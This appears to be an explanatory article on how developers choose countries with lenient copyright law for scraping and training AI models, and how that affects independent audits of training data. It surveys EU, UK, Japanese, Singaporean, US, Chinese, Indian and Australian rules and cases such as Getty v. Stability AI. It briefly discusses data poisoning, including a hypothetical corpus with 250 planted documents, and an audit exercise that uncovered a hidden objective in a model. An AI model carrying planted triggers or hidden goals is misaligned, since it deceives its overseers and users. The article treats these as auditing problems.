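# Training data jurisdiction shopping and its effect on auditing what models learned

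## What are training data jurisdiction shopping and a training data audit?

Training data jurisdiction shopping is the practice of choosing where to collect data, store it or train an AI model based on local law. Developers train the models behind chatbots and image generators on a corpus, the full collection of text, images or other material used in training. Countries' laws differ on whether a developer may copy other people's books, pictures and web pages into a corpus without permission, so a company can in principle copy the material where the rules are loosest and sell the model somewhere stricter. Poesen, in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, gives the simplest case, in which a developer in country Z trains its model in country X to avoid Z's copyright law, then brings the finished model back to sell in Z. Poesen calls this forum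 shopping, though lawyers more often use that phrase for picking a favorable court.

In a training data audit, someone independent of the developer examines a corpus or records about it. The auditor might be looking for pirated books, patients' medical records, or documents that an attacker planted. A developer that moves its data abroad because of copyright law may also put it out of reach of auditors who want to inspect it for other reasons.

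### From web page to finished model

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on generative AI, describes how developers collect training data. Some run crawlers, programs that automatically load and save web pages, while others download existing collections. Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, by its own account supplied 82% of the raw text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Developers also buy licenses from publishers and data brokers, reuse what their customers have typed, and sometimes download from shadow libraries, which are pirate collections of whole books.

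Developers then curate the raw data. They filter out duplicates, mislabeled images and explicit material. LAION-5B's developers, for example, discarded about 90% of 50 billion pairs of images and captions to make their image dataset. Developers also clean the documents, deleting "next" buttons and counts of likes. This sometimes removes the name of the author or copyright owner, which makes it harder to tell later where a document came from. Finally, they merge several datasets into one. The Pile, a corpus used to train a number of language models, draws on 22 smaller collections. One of these, Books3, held 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing source. Curation on this scale is expensive, so some developers rely wholly or partly on datasets that other organizations collected and curated.

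To train a model, the developer copies the corpus to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. Software compares the model's predictions with the actual text and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. The developer can stop training at any point and resume it with other data, or another company can take over. At release, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download.

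*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in generative AI, describes the process as a supply chain of eight stages, starting with the creation of the original works, with "many hands" at potentially many organizations. Those organizations have no technical need to be in the same country. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued three scraping firms and the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit alleges that the firms harvested its users' posts through Google search results to resell them, and that Perplexity bought from at least one of the firms, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025). TechInformed places the three firms in Lithuania, Russia and Texas. Two of the three firms have said they will defend themselves, and Perplexity says it has never trained AI models on content, PPC Land reports. The case is therefore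 an example of an alleged cross-border trade in scraped data, but it does not establish that the data was used to train a model.

Training can also be moved abroad. Four Chinese engineers may have flown to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, rented roughly 300 servers and gone home with the results, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025) summarizes. The attraction was access to Nvidia's advanced chips. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) explains that the United States restricts their export to China. Copyright was not a reported motive. The trip is an example of offshoring, which means collecting data, storing it or training a model outside the country where the model is sold, whatever the motive. Training in a foreign data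 center is not in itself evidence that anyone was shopping for lenient copyright law.

### Why copyright comes up first

Developers cannot train a model without copying works, and copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying. The U.S. Copyright Office finds that developers make copies at nearly every step. They copy a work when they download it, move it between storage systems, convert its format and place it in a filtered subset. They copy it again when they load the corpus for training, and briefly as each batch passes through the model. Each copy needs a license or a legal excuse, even if the developer later deletes the corpus.

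Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital material to extract patterns, and it usually requires copying the material first. Many countries have a TDM exception in their copyright law, which allows this copying without the rights holder's permission. Under the EU's general exception, a rights holder can block mining with an opt-out, a usually machine-readable statement that a work may not be mined. American courts instead apply a broader test called fair use.

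Location matters because a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country, a principle called territoriality. When copying happens in several places, the parties can argue about which act counts. In a current dispute with the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI says it trained on servers abroad, outside the scope of Indian law, while ANI says the training began when OpenAI took content from ANI's website in India, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). In July 2026 a judge accepted that Indian law applied but ruled that an exemption for research protected OpenAI's use. The Delhi High Court was due to hear OpenAI's appeal on December 5.

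The weights raise a separate difficulty because they may be sent to countries that the corpus never enters. If they contain copies of the training material, copying the model there could infringe too. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks this is possible only if the model has memorized a substantial amount of protected expression. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Office that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up around 80,000 gigabytes, far too much to compress into the model. That seems right about the images as a whole, but a model could still have memorized some of them.

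### What an auditor can examine

Audits of AI companies cover much more than data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities within them: verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyzes the properties of a system or organization. An auditor of training data might verify a developer's statement that it removed every book from a pirate library, or do the usually harder work of evaluating the corpus by searching it for anything harmful, with no statement to check.

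The most direct way to audit training data is to examine the corpus itself. An auditor who has the files can search them, count them and run detection software of their own choosing. The auditor still has to establish that these are the files the developer trained on. They also have to establish the proportions, because developers often set up training to draw on some sources, such as Wikipedia, more often than others.

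Records about the corpus are smaller and easier to send across a border than the corpus itself. They mainly cover provenance, meaning where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed before training. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that developers log the sources of each part of a corpus, the collection method, the license terms, the filtering rules, the resulting dataset versions and who approved any exceptions. They want the log to be tamper-evident, so that later edits can be detected. They also observe that no single organization controls a model's full lifecycle, so a complete history has to combine the logs of several companies. Even an accurate entry, such as "forum posts, collected in March, duplicates removed", could leave an auditor unaware that one of the posts was malicious.

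An auditor who can get neither the corpus nor the records can still examine the finished model. Statisticians sometimes use "training-data auditing" to mean only this kind of examination. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents a method for testing whether a developer used particular documents, based only on the model's outputs. The method relies on the fact that language models tend to predict text from their training data a little better than comparable text outside it. Testing whether a given item was in the training data is called membership inference. It suits a publisher who suspects that a developer copied its journals, but it is much less useful to someone who does not yet know which document to test.

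Developers decide how much of this auditors can see, unless a law or contract requires them to provide access. Brundage and colleagues list training data summaries as one kind of access, and they define white-box access, the most comprehensive level, to include the training data itself.

### What the audit is for

People want audits of training data for several reasons, and the reason determines what they need to see. A copyright owner wants to know whether particular works were used for training, and on what terms. The owner already has the works, so a list of sources or a membership test may be enough. A privacy auditor looks for personal information in the corpus, but giving the auditor access exposes that information to one more person.

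Dangerous content is training material that is illegal to possess or that teaches a seriously harmful capability. To find it, an auditor has to search the contents of documents, because a list of websites is not enough. If the material is illegal to possess, the auditor may also need legal permission to search for it.

Data poisoning means planting material in a corpus so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An auditor looking for this material is working against the attacker, who chooses what the planted documents look like and has a strong incentive to make them resemble the documents around them.

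A rule written for one of these purposes can therefore do little for another. For example, if a law made developers publish the main websites from which they collected data, a newspaper could check the list for its own name. An investigator looking for poisoned pages would learn almost nothing from the list, because attackers can plant such pages on respectable sites. Privacy law may even hinder safety inspectors by restricting who can see the corpus they want to search.

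Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of model behavior in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and also found that the access an audit needs depends on its purpose. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who had swapped in a false answer. The "data" in the title means queries to the model, so the experiments don't measure how useful access to a training corpus is.

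### An invented developer

In a hypothetical case, a US developer hires a scraping contractor in country A, which has a broad text and data mining (TDM) exception. The developer filters the data and trains its model on rented servers in country B, then sells access to the model in the EU, the UK and California. Neither the developer nor the contractor knows that an attacker has poisoned 250 of the corpus's one billion documents. Poisoning experiments have used similarly small numbers of poisoned documents.

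| Step | Who does it | Where | What an auditor might find there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling and download | Contractor | Country A | Raw pages, crawl logs |
| Filtering and training | Developer, on rented servers | Country B | The corpus, filter settings, training logs |
| Management | Developer | United States | Contracts, approvals, the final weights |
| Sale | Developer | EU, UK, California | Access to the model |

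A French publisher can query the model from Paris about the books it publishes. A safety official in London who is worried about poisoning has no suspect document to start from, and the files that would help are held by two companies in two foreign countries. The developer could have refused to show anyone the files even if it had kept them all in California, so geography alone doesn't explain the official's difficulty.

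### Four claims to test

The argument that jurisdiction shopping undermines audits depends on four claims, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. National rules on copying for AI training differ enough to give a developer a reason to move.

2. A developer can escape the stricter rules by moving. Poesen believes that under current EU law it largely can, and notes that several other scholars disagree.

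3. Moving reduces outsiders' access to the corpus and its records. The fair comparison is with a developer that stays at home, where access may already be poor: Goyal and colleagues describe companies resisting auditors' requests for access to their models on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy, neither of which depends on a border.

4. Audits need that access. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in the model, and a team that could only send it queries did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the exercise cannot show how much the data contributed.

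## How do national rules on copying data for training differ?

A company that wants to copy books and web pages to train a commercial model needs a license in the UK but usually not in Japan. In the EU, the answer depends on whether the owners have opted out, and in the United States, on how a court later judges the facts.

### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which member states apply through their own national laws. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes any contract term that conflicts with this exception unenforceable. A research organization must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research,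 or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for TDM for any purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. This permission does not apply if the rights holder has opted out. Many websites opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. A contract can also override Article 4, because Article 7 does not protect it.

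Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) point out in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* that the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives little guidance on what makes an opt-out effective. They also consider it uncertain whether Article 4, the directive's exception for text and data mining (TDM), covers training AI models at all. The directive defines TDM as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations", and training does extract patterns. The counterargument is that a generative model also learns how authors express themselves and can then produce work that competes with theirs, which legislators were not thinking about in 2019. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v. Google*.

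In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a suit that the German music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce. The court accepted that the text and data mining (TDM) exception covers copying to assemble and analyze a corpus, but held that it does not cover lyrics memorized in the model's weights. On that reasoning, a developer could build its corpus lawfully and still infringe copyright with the finished model.

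### How research copying can feed commercial models

Since Article 3 has no opt-out, companies have an interest in letting a research body do the copying. The leading case is *LAION v. Kneschke*. LAION, the German non-profit behind the image dataset LAION-5B, took links and captions from Common Crawl's archive, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the caption matched it. It discarded the poor matches and published the remaining links and captions for free, without the images.

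One of the images was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION had downloaded from a stock-photo agency's website. The agency's terms of use banned automated programs. Kneschke sued over the download, and in September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under Germany's version of Article 3. The judges regarded building a dataset as scientific research, even though any discoveries would come later, when someone used it. Companies also used the dataset, but the judges did not think this mattered. Kneschke pointed to LAION's ties with Stability AI, but the court saw no evidence that the company had preferential access.

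The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 on broader grounds, holding that LAION could rely on the German versions of both Article 3 and Article 4. The court found that the agency's ban did not count as an opt-out because it was written in ordinary English, which was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. That reasoning may not help a developer who crawls the same site today, since software now reads ordinary English easily. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

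LAION's permission does not pass to the companies that use its dataset. A company that follows the links and downloads the pictures makes new copies, and it needs its own legal basis for them. In Germany that would be Article 4, so the company would have to leave out any picture whose owner had opted out. In Japan the company could rely on a much broader exception. It still benefits from the expensive sorting that the non-profit has already done. A non-profit can therefore compile a dataset under one country's research exception, and a company can then copy the pictures under another country's commercial exception.

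Publishing links also lets LAION avoid a restriction in German law, which allows researchers to share their copies only with a limited circle of collaborators and with people checking the quality of the work. But web pages change, so auditors who follow the links years later may find different pictures from those that LAION examined or that a company trained on.

The research body can also train the model itself. Researchers at LMU Munich helped develop the image model Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION's images. Stability AI provided the computing power and then built commercial products on the model. A company that takes over trained weights need not copy any images from the corpus, unless the weights contain memorized ones. The Hamburg case concerned only the creation of a dataset, so the courts did not decide whether Article 3 covers training a model for such a handover.

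### The UK's narrower exception

The UK left the EU without adopting its 2019 copyright directive and still relies on section 29A, added to the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act in 2014. Anyone with lawful access to a work, whether a hobbyist or a university, may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. They must acknowledge the source unless that is impractical. Contract terms that try to prevent such copying are unenforceable.

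Section 29A also makes it harder to do what LAION did. The copy becomes infringing if the researcher passes it to someone else without the owner's permission or uses it for any other purpose. A British university could not give its collection of copied books to a company without that permission. It might still publish a list of links, since a link is not a copy.

The UK government has spent years considering a broader exception for text and data mining (TDM). Its consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* followed in March 2026. The consultation set out four options: leave the law alone, always require a license, create a broad TDM exception with no opt-out, or create one with an opt-out and transparency rules, much like the EU's. The government originally preferred the opt-out version. In its *Copyright and artificial intelligence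 impact assessment*, officials recall judging that existing law fell short on control, transparency and access.

The government has nonetheless kept that law for now. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the government dropped its preferred option and endorsed no other, citing a lack of evidence and the differences between countries. There is currently no proposal for an AI training exception. According to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), a developer who copies protected works in the UK for commercial training therefore still needs a license.

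### Japan and Singapore

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example of such a purpose. It applies equally to companies and universities, and copyright holders cannot opt out.

Japan's exception does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. In the agency's view, an owner's objection to training does not by itself remove a work from the exception. But if a site blocks AI crawlers and its owner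 appears to be preparing to sell the content as training data, getting around the block could fall outside the exception.

The developer's purpose can also exclude copying from the article's exception. Someone who trains a model on one illustrator's drawings so that it will reproduce recognizable parts of them intends other people to enjoy those drawings. The agency regards that as a second purpose alongside analysis, so the exception does not cover the copying.

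These limits make Japan less lenient than its reputation suggests. Kyrychenko and colleagues repeat reports that Japan permits training even on material from illegal sites and that companies can use "whatever they want", but they do not mention the limit on unreasonable prejudice. Unlike the British, European and Singaporean exceptions, Article 30-4 does not require lawful access. But the agency warns that a developer who knowingly collects from pirate sites is more likely to be liable if its model later produces infringing material. Article 30-4 leaves open whether a contract can override it.

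Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 is more explicit. Section 244 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, a good description of training. Companies may rely on this exception, copyright owners cannot opt out, and section 187 voids contract terms that restrict it.

Singapore attaches stricter conditions to copying than Japan does. The developer must have lawful access to the work, which rules out getting around a paywall. A developer generally cannot use the exception if it knows that its source is a pirated copy, or if it should have known that the site it copied from flagrantly infringes copyright. It may not use the copies for any purpose outside the exception, and it may share them only to verify the results or for collaborative research or study. A developer could therefore copy the open web with more legal certainty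 in Singapore than in Japan, but it would have a weaker case for copying a shadow library.

### The United States

In the United States, a developer who copies without a license relies on fair use, a defense that courts assess after the copying. They weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Much of the argument about purpose concerns whether the use is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work rather than merely replacing it.

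The United States long looked permissive because its courts had approved large copying projects, most famously Google's scanning of whole libraries to build a book search engine. Two rulings by federal judges in San Francisco in June 2025 seemed at first to extend that tolerance to generative AI.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over Anthropic's use of books to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including Books3. Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and he also approved the scanning of purchased books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) reports that he analyzed training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library. He did not accept that storage as fair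 use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 per book.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, but on much narrower grounds. Chhabria agreed that training was transformative but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a model can produce enormous numbers of competing books and a class of pupils can't. Chhabria thought these books could dilute the market for the originals, and wrote that in many cases this would make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the point and offered no meaningful evidence for it. Other authors could win on the same claim with better evidence.

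The first US appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. In September 2026 the Third Circuit decided a dispute between Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and the startup ROSS Intelligence (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves 2026). ROSS wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The court held that 2,243 of these headnotes were original enough for copyright and that using them was not fair use.

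ROSS's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote, because its search engine displayed only court opinions, which nobody owns. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains why this failed. The court focused on the finished product rather than the training step, and that product helped lawyers find relevant law, just as Westlaw did. It called the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had copied less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court thought even that was more than ROSS needed, because it could have written its questions from ten million free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", the judges wrote. The effect on the market also counted against ROSS, which had set out to replace Westlaw. Only the nature of the headnotes, which were published and largely factual, slightly favored ROSS.

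This reasoning applies less closely to a general chatbot than to a model that competes directly with its sources, such as a news assistant trained on newspapers. ROSS's system generated no text, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general chatbot also has many purposes that a novel doesn't, and its developer can't find ten million free novels that would work as well for training.

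The ruling still matters beyond legal search. It is precedential, so it binds the federal trial courts in the circuit (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026), including the one in Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated and can therefore be sued. Courts elsewhere, including those in New York, may follow or ignore it. OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked for summary judgment on fair use in New York. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group representing rights holders, filed a brief in October arguing that a licensing market for training data now exists and that knowingly using pirated sources should count heavily against a developer. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, concluded in November that American courts had not settled the question.

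The United States can no longer safely be called permissive, but calling it prohibitive would also be wrong, since both generative AI developers won on the training itself. A developer in Singapore can check its plans against a list of conditions before it copies anything, while one in the United States may wait years to learn whether its copying was legal. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, ROSS shut down in 2021 because of the cost of the case, and the appeal ended in 2026. If the copying is found to be illegal, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that the developer willfully infringed.

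American law gives an opt-out no formal effect. A website's terms of use may still matter, because fair use is a defense to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Courts disagree about when federal copyright law displaces such contract claims.

### China, India and Australia

China has no text and data mining exception. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that its 2023 rules on generative AI services forbid providers to infringe others' intellectual property rights in training. The rules do not settle whether copying for training infringes those rights, and neither do the Chinese court decisions that hold AI platforms liable for infringing material their models produced.

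India has no TDM exception either, but its law allows fair dealing for private or personal use, including research. OpenAI won against ANI under that exemption in July 2026. If the ruling survives the appeal, commercial developers could have wide freedom in India, but for now it is a weak basis for planning. In December 2025, a government committee proposed a different approach, a compulsory license that would let developers use any lawfully accessed work if they paid royalties, with no right for owners to refuse.

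Australia's fair dealing exceptions cover research or study but do not specifically cover text and data mining (TDM). In October 2025 the government ruled out adding a TDM exception and turned to licensing, so a commercial developer copying data there should assume it needs permission.

| Place | May a company copy for commercial training? | Main conditions | Can the owner block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
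| EU, Article 3 | No, research and heritage bodies only | Scientific research, lawful access | No |
| EU, Article 4 | Probably | Lawful access | Yes, by opt-out or contract |
| UK, section 29A | No | Non-commercial research, lawful access, no passing on of copies | Not by contract |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Yes | No purpose of enjoyment, no unreasonable prejudice to the owner | Not by objection alone; contract unsettled |
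| Singapore, section 244 | Yes | Lawful access, no knowing use of pirated copies, limits on supply | No |
| United States, fair use | Depends on the case | Four factors, weighed afterward | No formal opt-out; contract claims possible |
| China | Unsettled | No infringement of intellectual property | Unsettled |
| India | Disputed in court | Research exemption, if it applies | Unsettled |
| Australia | Generally no | License | Yes, by refusing a license |

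For commercial developers, the rules differ most between the UK or Australia, which are stricter, and Japan or Singapore. The difference is large enough to be a reason to move. A developer in the EU would gain less by moving, and the gain depends on how many of the sources it wants have opted out.

### Where the invented developer stands

Suppose the developer's corpus includes text from the French publisher's books, which the contractor found on the open web. The legal position then depends on which real countries we choose for A, where the contractor scraped the text, and B, where the developer trained the model.

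If both steps happened in Japan, the copying would probably be lawful. Article 30-4 covers the contractor's collection and the developer's training, since both serve data analysis. The main uncertainty is whether the publisher already sells its books as a dataset for analysis. If it does, the copying could unreasonably prejudice its interests.

Singapore's rules seem equally permissive except in how they treat the contractor, which made copies and supplied them to a customer. Section 244 allows that only for verification or for collaborative research or study, and an ordinary sale of scraped data fits neither purpose well. The developer would have a stronger legal position if it ran the crawler itself.

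In the EU, a scraping company is not a research organization, so both firms would have to rely on Article 4. They would have to show that the text was lawfully accessible and that the publisher had not opted out. If the text came from a pirate site, they would probably fail the access requirement. If it came from the publisher's own site, the outcome could depend on the wording of a robots.txt file. Even if they met both conditions, the Court of Justice could read Article 4 more narrowly than the German courts have.

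In the UK or Australia, the developer would need a license for the books. A UK developer couldn't avoid this by hiring a non-profit to do the scraping, because section 29A forbids the non-profit to pass on its copies.

An American court would ask where the contractor found the books and whether the model competes with them. The developer could not count on blaming the contractor, since ROSS also outsourced its copying and did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible. In India the developer would depend on the July 2026 ruling, and in China it could rely on little beyond the absence of a clear prohibition.

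The 250 poisoned documents do not change these answers, because copyright law covers who owns a document, not whether it is harmful. If the attacker wrote the poisoned pages, they may be the least legally risky documents in the corpus to copy, because the attacker wants crawlers to take them and has no reason to opt out or sue.

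## Can a developer avoid a country's copyright rules by training elsewhere?

A developer that does all its copying abroad can usually avoid a country's copyright law during training. It may still face that law when it brings the model back to sell, because copying the weights or answering customers' questions can also infringe copyright.

### Which country's law applies

In the EU, Article 8 of Rome II, a regulation on disputes that don't arise from a contract, requires courts to decide a copyright claim under the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. The parties cannot agree to use a different country's law. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU.

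A copyright owner can choose which country's law to claim under, but that law may not cover what the developer did. If a French publisher claims protection under French law, the court applies French copyright law, which covers only acts done in France. On Poesen's account, the claim fails if the developer downloaded and stored the books in another country. The publisher can try again under that country's law, but it may allow the copying.

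Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, borrows an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert. A company does all its data mining and training in Japan, then offers the model in the EU, and a European copyright owner who had opted out sues. A European court might not be able to hear the case, because the copying happened in Japan. If it did hear the case, Japanese law would govern the copying, and the company would probably win even if the same training would have infringed copyright in Germany.

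Whether a court can hear a case and which law it applies are separate questions. In *Hejduk*, an Austrian photographer sued a German company in Austria over photographs on its website. The EU's Court of Justice let the Austrian court hear the case because the site was accessible there, but allowed it to award damages only for harm in Austria. Suing a developer in a local court therefore doesn't bring its foreign copying under local law.

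To benefit from territoriality, a developer has to move every step that involves copying, because courts generally assess each act under the law of the place where it happened. Suppose the developer's contractor scrapes the French publisher's books in Japan and the developer trains there, but its engineers keep a working copy of the corpus in London. The London copy needs a license under UK law. Moving only the scraping helps even less, since training involves copying the whole corpus again. Quintais warns that keeping all the relevant activity in one place would be "far from straightforward", and that some link to the EU may remain.

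Moving training also puts the developer under another country's copyright law. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in both London and the United States over Stable Diffusion. In London, Stability argued that it had trained the model abroad, but that defense does not help it in an American court.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty's London case against Stability is the clearest test so far of whether training abroad works as a defense. Getty sued in 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Stability has its headquarters in London but said the training took place outside the UK. In December 2023, High Court judge Joanna Smith allowed the training claim to go to trial because she was not satisfied that the evidence on location was complete.

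Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025, having found no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Stability's UK headquarters was not enough to support the claim, which depended on where the copying happened. Getty had to prove the location of servers that Stability had rented and knew far more about. In this case, the developers' published notes on an early version of the model at least offered a public clue by listing Amazon servers in the eastern United States.

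Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or trade in infringing copies. Under section 27(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule covers pirated DVDs pressed abroad, and Getty argued that it also covered the weights of Stable Diffusion. Training the model in the UK would have involved unlicensed copying, so on Getty's argument anyone who brought the weights into the country was importing an infringing copy.

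In her November 2025 ruling, Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so weights downloaded over the internet could qualify. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained the work at some point, however briefly. An earlier English ruling had treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy while it held a copied game. Training had adjusted Stable Diffusion's weights in response to Getty's photographs, but the weights had never held the photographs, and Getty did not argue that they had.

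Under Smith's reading, a developer can copy works abroad and distribute the resulting weights in the UK, as long as the weights contain no copies. Getty's reading would remove most of the advantage of training abroad, because a court would ask whether the same training would have infringed copyright in the UK, and commercial training without a license usually would. Even a model trained lawfully in Singapore could then be an infringing copy when imported into the UK, although the importer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the model was infringing.

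In November 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The BPI, which represents British record companies, also warned the court about offshore training. Record companies have an interest in the result because recordings are as easy to copy abroad as photographs. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

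Even if Getty wins, developers could avoid the rule by keeping the weights abroad and selling only access, because the claim depends on the weights entering the UK. A British customer who sends queries to a model on an American server doesn't import anything. Companies that publish their weights for download would face a greater risk of liability.

### When the model contains copied works

The result in London might have been different if Getty had shown that the weights contained its pictures. According to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), a Munich court agreed with the music rights society GEMA that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics. ChatGPT produced recognizable versions of the lyrics in response to simple prompts, which the court took as evidence that they were in the model. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored as numerical values spread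 across the weights.

If the weights contain a work, copying the weights also copies the work. A German court can therefore examine a copy of the model made in Germany, even if the company trained it entirely in Texas. The chatbot's answers are a second act in Germany, because they deliver the lyrics to users there. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for the answers as well.

GEMA has also sued the American company Suno in Munich, alleging that its song-generating model produced tracks very close to well-known songs such as "Forever Young". A German court can assess a track that a customer receives in Germany, whatever it decides about the model's weights.

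Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, describes the Getty and GEMA rulings as divergent. Some of the difference comes from the evidence, since the Munich court had lyrics that the chatbot could repeat, while in London nobody claimed that the weights stored the photographs. But the judges also seem to disagree about what weights are. The Munich court was willing to treat weights as a copy if someone could get the work out of them, while Smith, in London, stressed that weights are the product of learning from images and do not store them.

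Memorization helps only some copyright owners. A model usually memorizes a small part of its corpus, particularly texts that appear many times, such as famous lyrics. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training, and they can block answers that closely match known works. An author whose novel was copied once in Japan and never memorized would have no German copy to sue over. The argument about the weights also has the same weakness as Getty's import claim. Weights that stay on a foreign server are not a copy in Germany, so an owner's claim there would have to rest on the model's answers.

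### What the Gemini opinion adds

*Like Company v. Google*, the Hungarian case about Google's Gemini chatbot, also centers on the chatbot's answers. Preiss (2026) reports that judges at the Court of Justice asked at the March 2026 hearing whether Google's training abroad escaped copyright rules. Google's lawyers argued that Gemini does not store or reproduce the publisher's articles.

In November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). He discusses whether EU copyright law can protect owners against training outside the EU, but he treats the whole subject of training as hypothetical and describes some of his views on it as provisional. He advises the Court not to answer the two questions on training, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice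 of the European Union, 2026). He found no proof that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and he does not think training is an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's special right covers. If the judges follow him, their ruling will probably leave training abroad undecided.

Szpunar nevertheless writes that the EU's TDM exception generally covers the training of language models. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he attaches two conditions. The developer must have lawful access, which rules out using obvious pirate sites or getting around technical barriers, and it must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. He points to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires as a way for owners to check that a developer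 respected their opt-outs.

If the Court eventually agrees, developers will have less reason to leave the EU, because they could train there on any lawfully accessible work whose owner hasn't opted out. Moving would mainly help them use opted-out works. How useful that is depends on how many owners opt out and how good their material is. A news publisher's archive may be worth more to a developer than thousands of abandoned websites that never had a robots.txt file.

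Under Szpunar's analysis, where a model was trained is largely irrelevant to how the law treats its answers. Gemini can fetch current articles from the web and use them to write a reply, and he considers that EU law can regulate this use of press articles without breaching territoriality. The reply may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall to reach the article, or if it reuses the wording so recognizably that readers no longer need the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. The provider is responsible if infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

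A model trained in Singapore would face the same rules in Hungary as one trained in Paris. But a publisher who wins on these grounds learns only what the chatbot does with an article it fetches. The training corpus stays hidden, so the publisher still can't tell whether the developer trained on its archive.

### The dispute over Recital 106

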